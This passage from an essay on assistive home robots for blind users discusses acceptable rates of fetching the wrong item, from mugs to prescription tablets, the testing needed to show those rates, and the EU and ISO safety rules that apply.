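The next table illustrates this with four kinds of item, in order of severity. The accepted numbers of errors are invented, and another person could reasonably choose others. In this example, the user catches 99 per cent of the wrong mugs and 10 per cent of the other wrong items.

| Item | Harm if nobody notices | Requests a year | Undetected errors accepted | Highest *F* | Main safeguard |
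|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug or towel | Slight annoyance | 1,000 | 1 a year | 1 in 10 | Touch |
| Soup, with no allergy | Disappointing meal | 200 | 4 a year | 1 in 45 | Close view of the label |
| Lactose-free milk | A day of stomach pain | 300 | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 1,350 | Barcode |
| Prescription tablets | Hospital stay | 1,000 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 90,000 | Pharmacist's tag, camera and talking label |

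For mugs, users will demand a lower error rate than safety requires, since few people would keep a robot that brought the wrong mug one time in ten. A good recogniser that examines the label closely seems able to meet the limit for soup. To show that a robot meets the limit for milk, a manufacturer would need about 4,000 trials without an error, which is expensive but possible.

Showing that a whole robot meets the limit for tablets would take about 270,000 trials without an error, which is more than anyone could run. Testing each safeguard separately takes much less work. About 150 trials without an error would show that the camera confuses two bottles less than 2 per cent of the time, and about 600 would show that fewer than 0.5 per cent of tags are on the wrong bottle. If the two kinds of error are independent, a wrong bottle would then pass both checks less than one time in 10,000. The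 750 trials would not show that they are independent, so the testers would also have to look for causes that could make both checks fail together.

One in 10,000 is still nine times the limit in the table, but that limit depends on how many errors the user catches. If a talking label let the user catch 99 per cent of wrong bottles instead of 10 per cent, the highest acceptable *F* would rise from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,000. The camera and the tag would then meet it easily. For dangerous look-alikes, a better final check can therefore help more than a large improvement in recognition, as long as people use it.

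### How often people make such mistakes now

Another way to set a limit is to compare how often the robot makes mistakes with how often people do without one. If the robot picks the wrong medicine less often than its user would, it could lower the risk even though it sometimes fails.

People with sight loss already face a considerable risk of medication errors, but the studies do not measure it in a way that is easy to compare with a robot's error rate. *Visual impairment and medication safety* (Giles, Panagioti and colleagues, 2021) notes that people with impaired vision are more likely than others to experience medication errors, but gives no rate. *Challenges faced by blind patients using chronic medication at a tertiary hospital* (Poka, Chanyandura and Witika, 2022) reports a survey of 82 blind patients in South Africa, most of whom had some sight. Sixty per cent had trouble locating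 and identifying their medicines, and 64 per cent missed doses. These are shares of people, so someone who missed one dose counts the same as someone who misses one every week.

The two studies of touch labels in the review by Habibullah and colleagues come closer to giving an error rate. People who identified eye-drop bottles by their raised shapes made about one mistake in 13 attempts. With braille prescriptions, errors in taking medicines fell to 5 per cent, but the review does not make clear whether this means 5 per cent of people or of doses. If it means doses, someone who takes three a day would make about 55 errors a year, whereas 5 per cent of people would mean only that one person in 20 made an error. The errors may also include wrong amounts or times, which a robot that fetches the right bottle would not prevent.

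People's rate of one mistake in 13 would be a poor reason to trust a robot with medicines, even though an *F* of 5 per cent looks slightly better. At home, people also know where each bottle stands, and some have systems that hardly ever fail, such as keeping the morning tablets in the kitchen and the evening ones beside the bed. A robot that makes fewer mistakes than the average person could still increase the risk for people with such systems. The best test would be to compare how often the same person takes the wrong medicine with and without the robot, but none of these studies did that.

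### What the rules require

The rules that apply to a robot depend on what its manufacturer says it is for. ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots that help people in daily life. The current edition dates from 2014, and its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026. ISO's summary of the draft mentions functional safety (the reliability of protective controls) and physical contact between robots and people. The draft excludes medical applications, and the summary mentions no limit on how often a robot may misidentify an object.

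Engineers set numerical targets for functional safety, usually as dangerous failures per hour. These targets suit an emergency stop, which either works or is broken, but not a recogniser, which can mistake mushroom soup for tomato even when its hardware and software are working as designed.

If the robot counts as a medical device, its manufacturer would normally follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard for such devices. The standard requires the manufacturer to estimate each risk and decide in advance what level is acceptable, but it does not set that level.

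In the European Union, machines must meet legal safety requirements before a company can sell them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment cover, so a manufacturer might argue that it doesn't apply to a home robot.

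If the regulation does apply, the manufacturer has to identify the hazards and estimate how severe and how probable each injury is. A hazard is any potential source of injury or damage to health, which seems broad enough to include handing someone the wrong tablets, although most of the detailed requirements concern physical dangers such as moving parts. The manufacturer must then reduce the risks in a fixed order, first by making the design as safe as possible, then by adding protective measures, and only then by informing users of the risks that remain. A warning to check every item therefore could not substitute for a better design.

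Forbidding dangerous requests in the manual would not be enough either, because the regulation also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Many people already rely on AI alone to read medicine labels, so if the robot can pick up a pill bottle, some users will predictably ask it to. A manufacturer that does not want this use would have to make the robot refuse.

The regulation requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, which, read literally, allows no dangerous mistakes. But where current technology cannot achieve an objective, the machine only has to come as close as possible. The regulation also requires an interface that suits the machine's foreseeable users, and autonomous machines must communicate comprehensibly what they are going to do and why. Both requirements would support spoken explanations for blind users. The rules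 on control devices suit these users less well, because the devices must be "clearly visible", with pictograms where appropriate.

The EU's AI Act would originally have applied its own detailed requirements directly to high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, instead requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

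These requirements will cover a robot's recogniser only if it counts as high-risk. The amendments exclude AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience, but include AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The requirements could therefore apply to a recogniser when the robot fetches pills but not when it fetches mugs.

Even then, the AI is high-risk only if the robot needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the machinery rules, lists six categories that always need this assessment. One category is safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can change by itself. A home robot with a fixed recogniser might not belong to any of the six.

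Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. The 2026 amendments left this article unchanged. Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation sets a limit on how often a robot may fetch the wrong item. The manufacturer first decides what risk is acceptable, an outside body may have to review that decision, and the authorities can challenge it once the product is on sale. The user receives information about the remaining risk but has no formal part in deciding how much is acceptable.

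Under the Machinery Regulation, the Commission must consider three things when judging which kinds of machine need stricter assessment, namely how severe and reversible an injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid or limit the harm. Exposure corresponds roughly to *R*, and the chance to avoid harm to *c*. A manufacturer could use the same criteria to justify a different limit for each kind of item.

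### A fixed maximum or the user's choice

Some people would add a fixed maximum error rate to these rules. Their best argument is that users cannot learn the error rate from experience, whereas someone on an unsteady ladder can feel it wobble. A user who takes the wrong tablets and never finds out will think the robot is working perfectly, and after several years without a known mistake may be less careful than on the first day.

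People's confidence is also a poor guide to the risk. In *Pharmaceutical Services for Visually Impaired Patients*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, 77.5 per cent of visually impaired participants had some difficulty reading medicine packages. Yet 48.4 per cent felt confident handling medicines independently, and only 6.5 per cent said they were not confident. Some of the confident participants probably have good methods that don't involve reading the package, but the survey cannot show how many.

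A fixed maximum error rate would also protect people who never agreed to the risk. A guest with a nut allergy did not choose the robot that fetched the biscuits. The user may not have chosen it either if a care service or insurer bought it.

People who put independence first object that living without the robot has risks too. Habibullah and colleagues cite a study in the United Arab Emirates in which 94 per cent of participants could not manage their medicines independently. They say this fails to provide the self-determination that the United Nations disability convention demands. Depending on carers can also cut people off from a pharmacist's direct advice. Many of the people Hong and Kacorri interviewed preferred to look for an app's errors themselves rather than ask a sighted person.

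A strict maximum error rate could also leave a user worse off. Suppose someone takes three doses a day and, without a robot, misses one in ten, or about 110 a year. With a robot that fetches the medicine and gives reminders, the person misses one in a hundred, or about 11 a year, but takes a wrong tablet about once a year. A maximum of one error in 90,000 would keep this robot off the market, even though it may well improve the person's health, depending on which drug is taken by mistake.

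But the user seldom has to choose between that robot and no robot, because a pharmacist could attach a 20-cent tag that removes most of the remaining risk. In the braille study, the share of people who took their medicines without help rose from 21 to 93 per cent while errors fell, which suggests that safety and independence can improve together.

The risk people will accept also depends on whether they notice the errors. Hong and Kacorri cite research in which people tolerated error rates of up to 40 per cent in gesture recognition before they switched to another way of controlling a device. A person whose gesture fails usually finds out at once and can repeat it. That tolerance is no reason to think people would accept even a much lower rate of wrong medicines if they knew about it.

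Users need to know how large a risk is before they accept it. A manufacturer could report, for example, that its robot brought the wrong bottle twice in 3,000 requests for medicines in similar bottles, and that the true rate could be as high as one in 400. If manufacturers report these figures honestly, it is reasonable to let users set their own limits on the error rate for items like soup and shampoo.

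For medicines, a rule that requires a particular safeguard would be more practical than a maximum error rate. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a robot must read a pill bottle's tag before identifying it, but could never run 270,000 trials to measure the robot's error rate. If the tag is missing, the robot could still bring the bottle and tell the user that it cannot identify the contents. The user could then call a pharmacist, compare the bottle with others by touch, or decide not to take the medicine.
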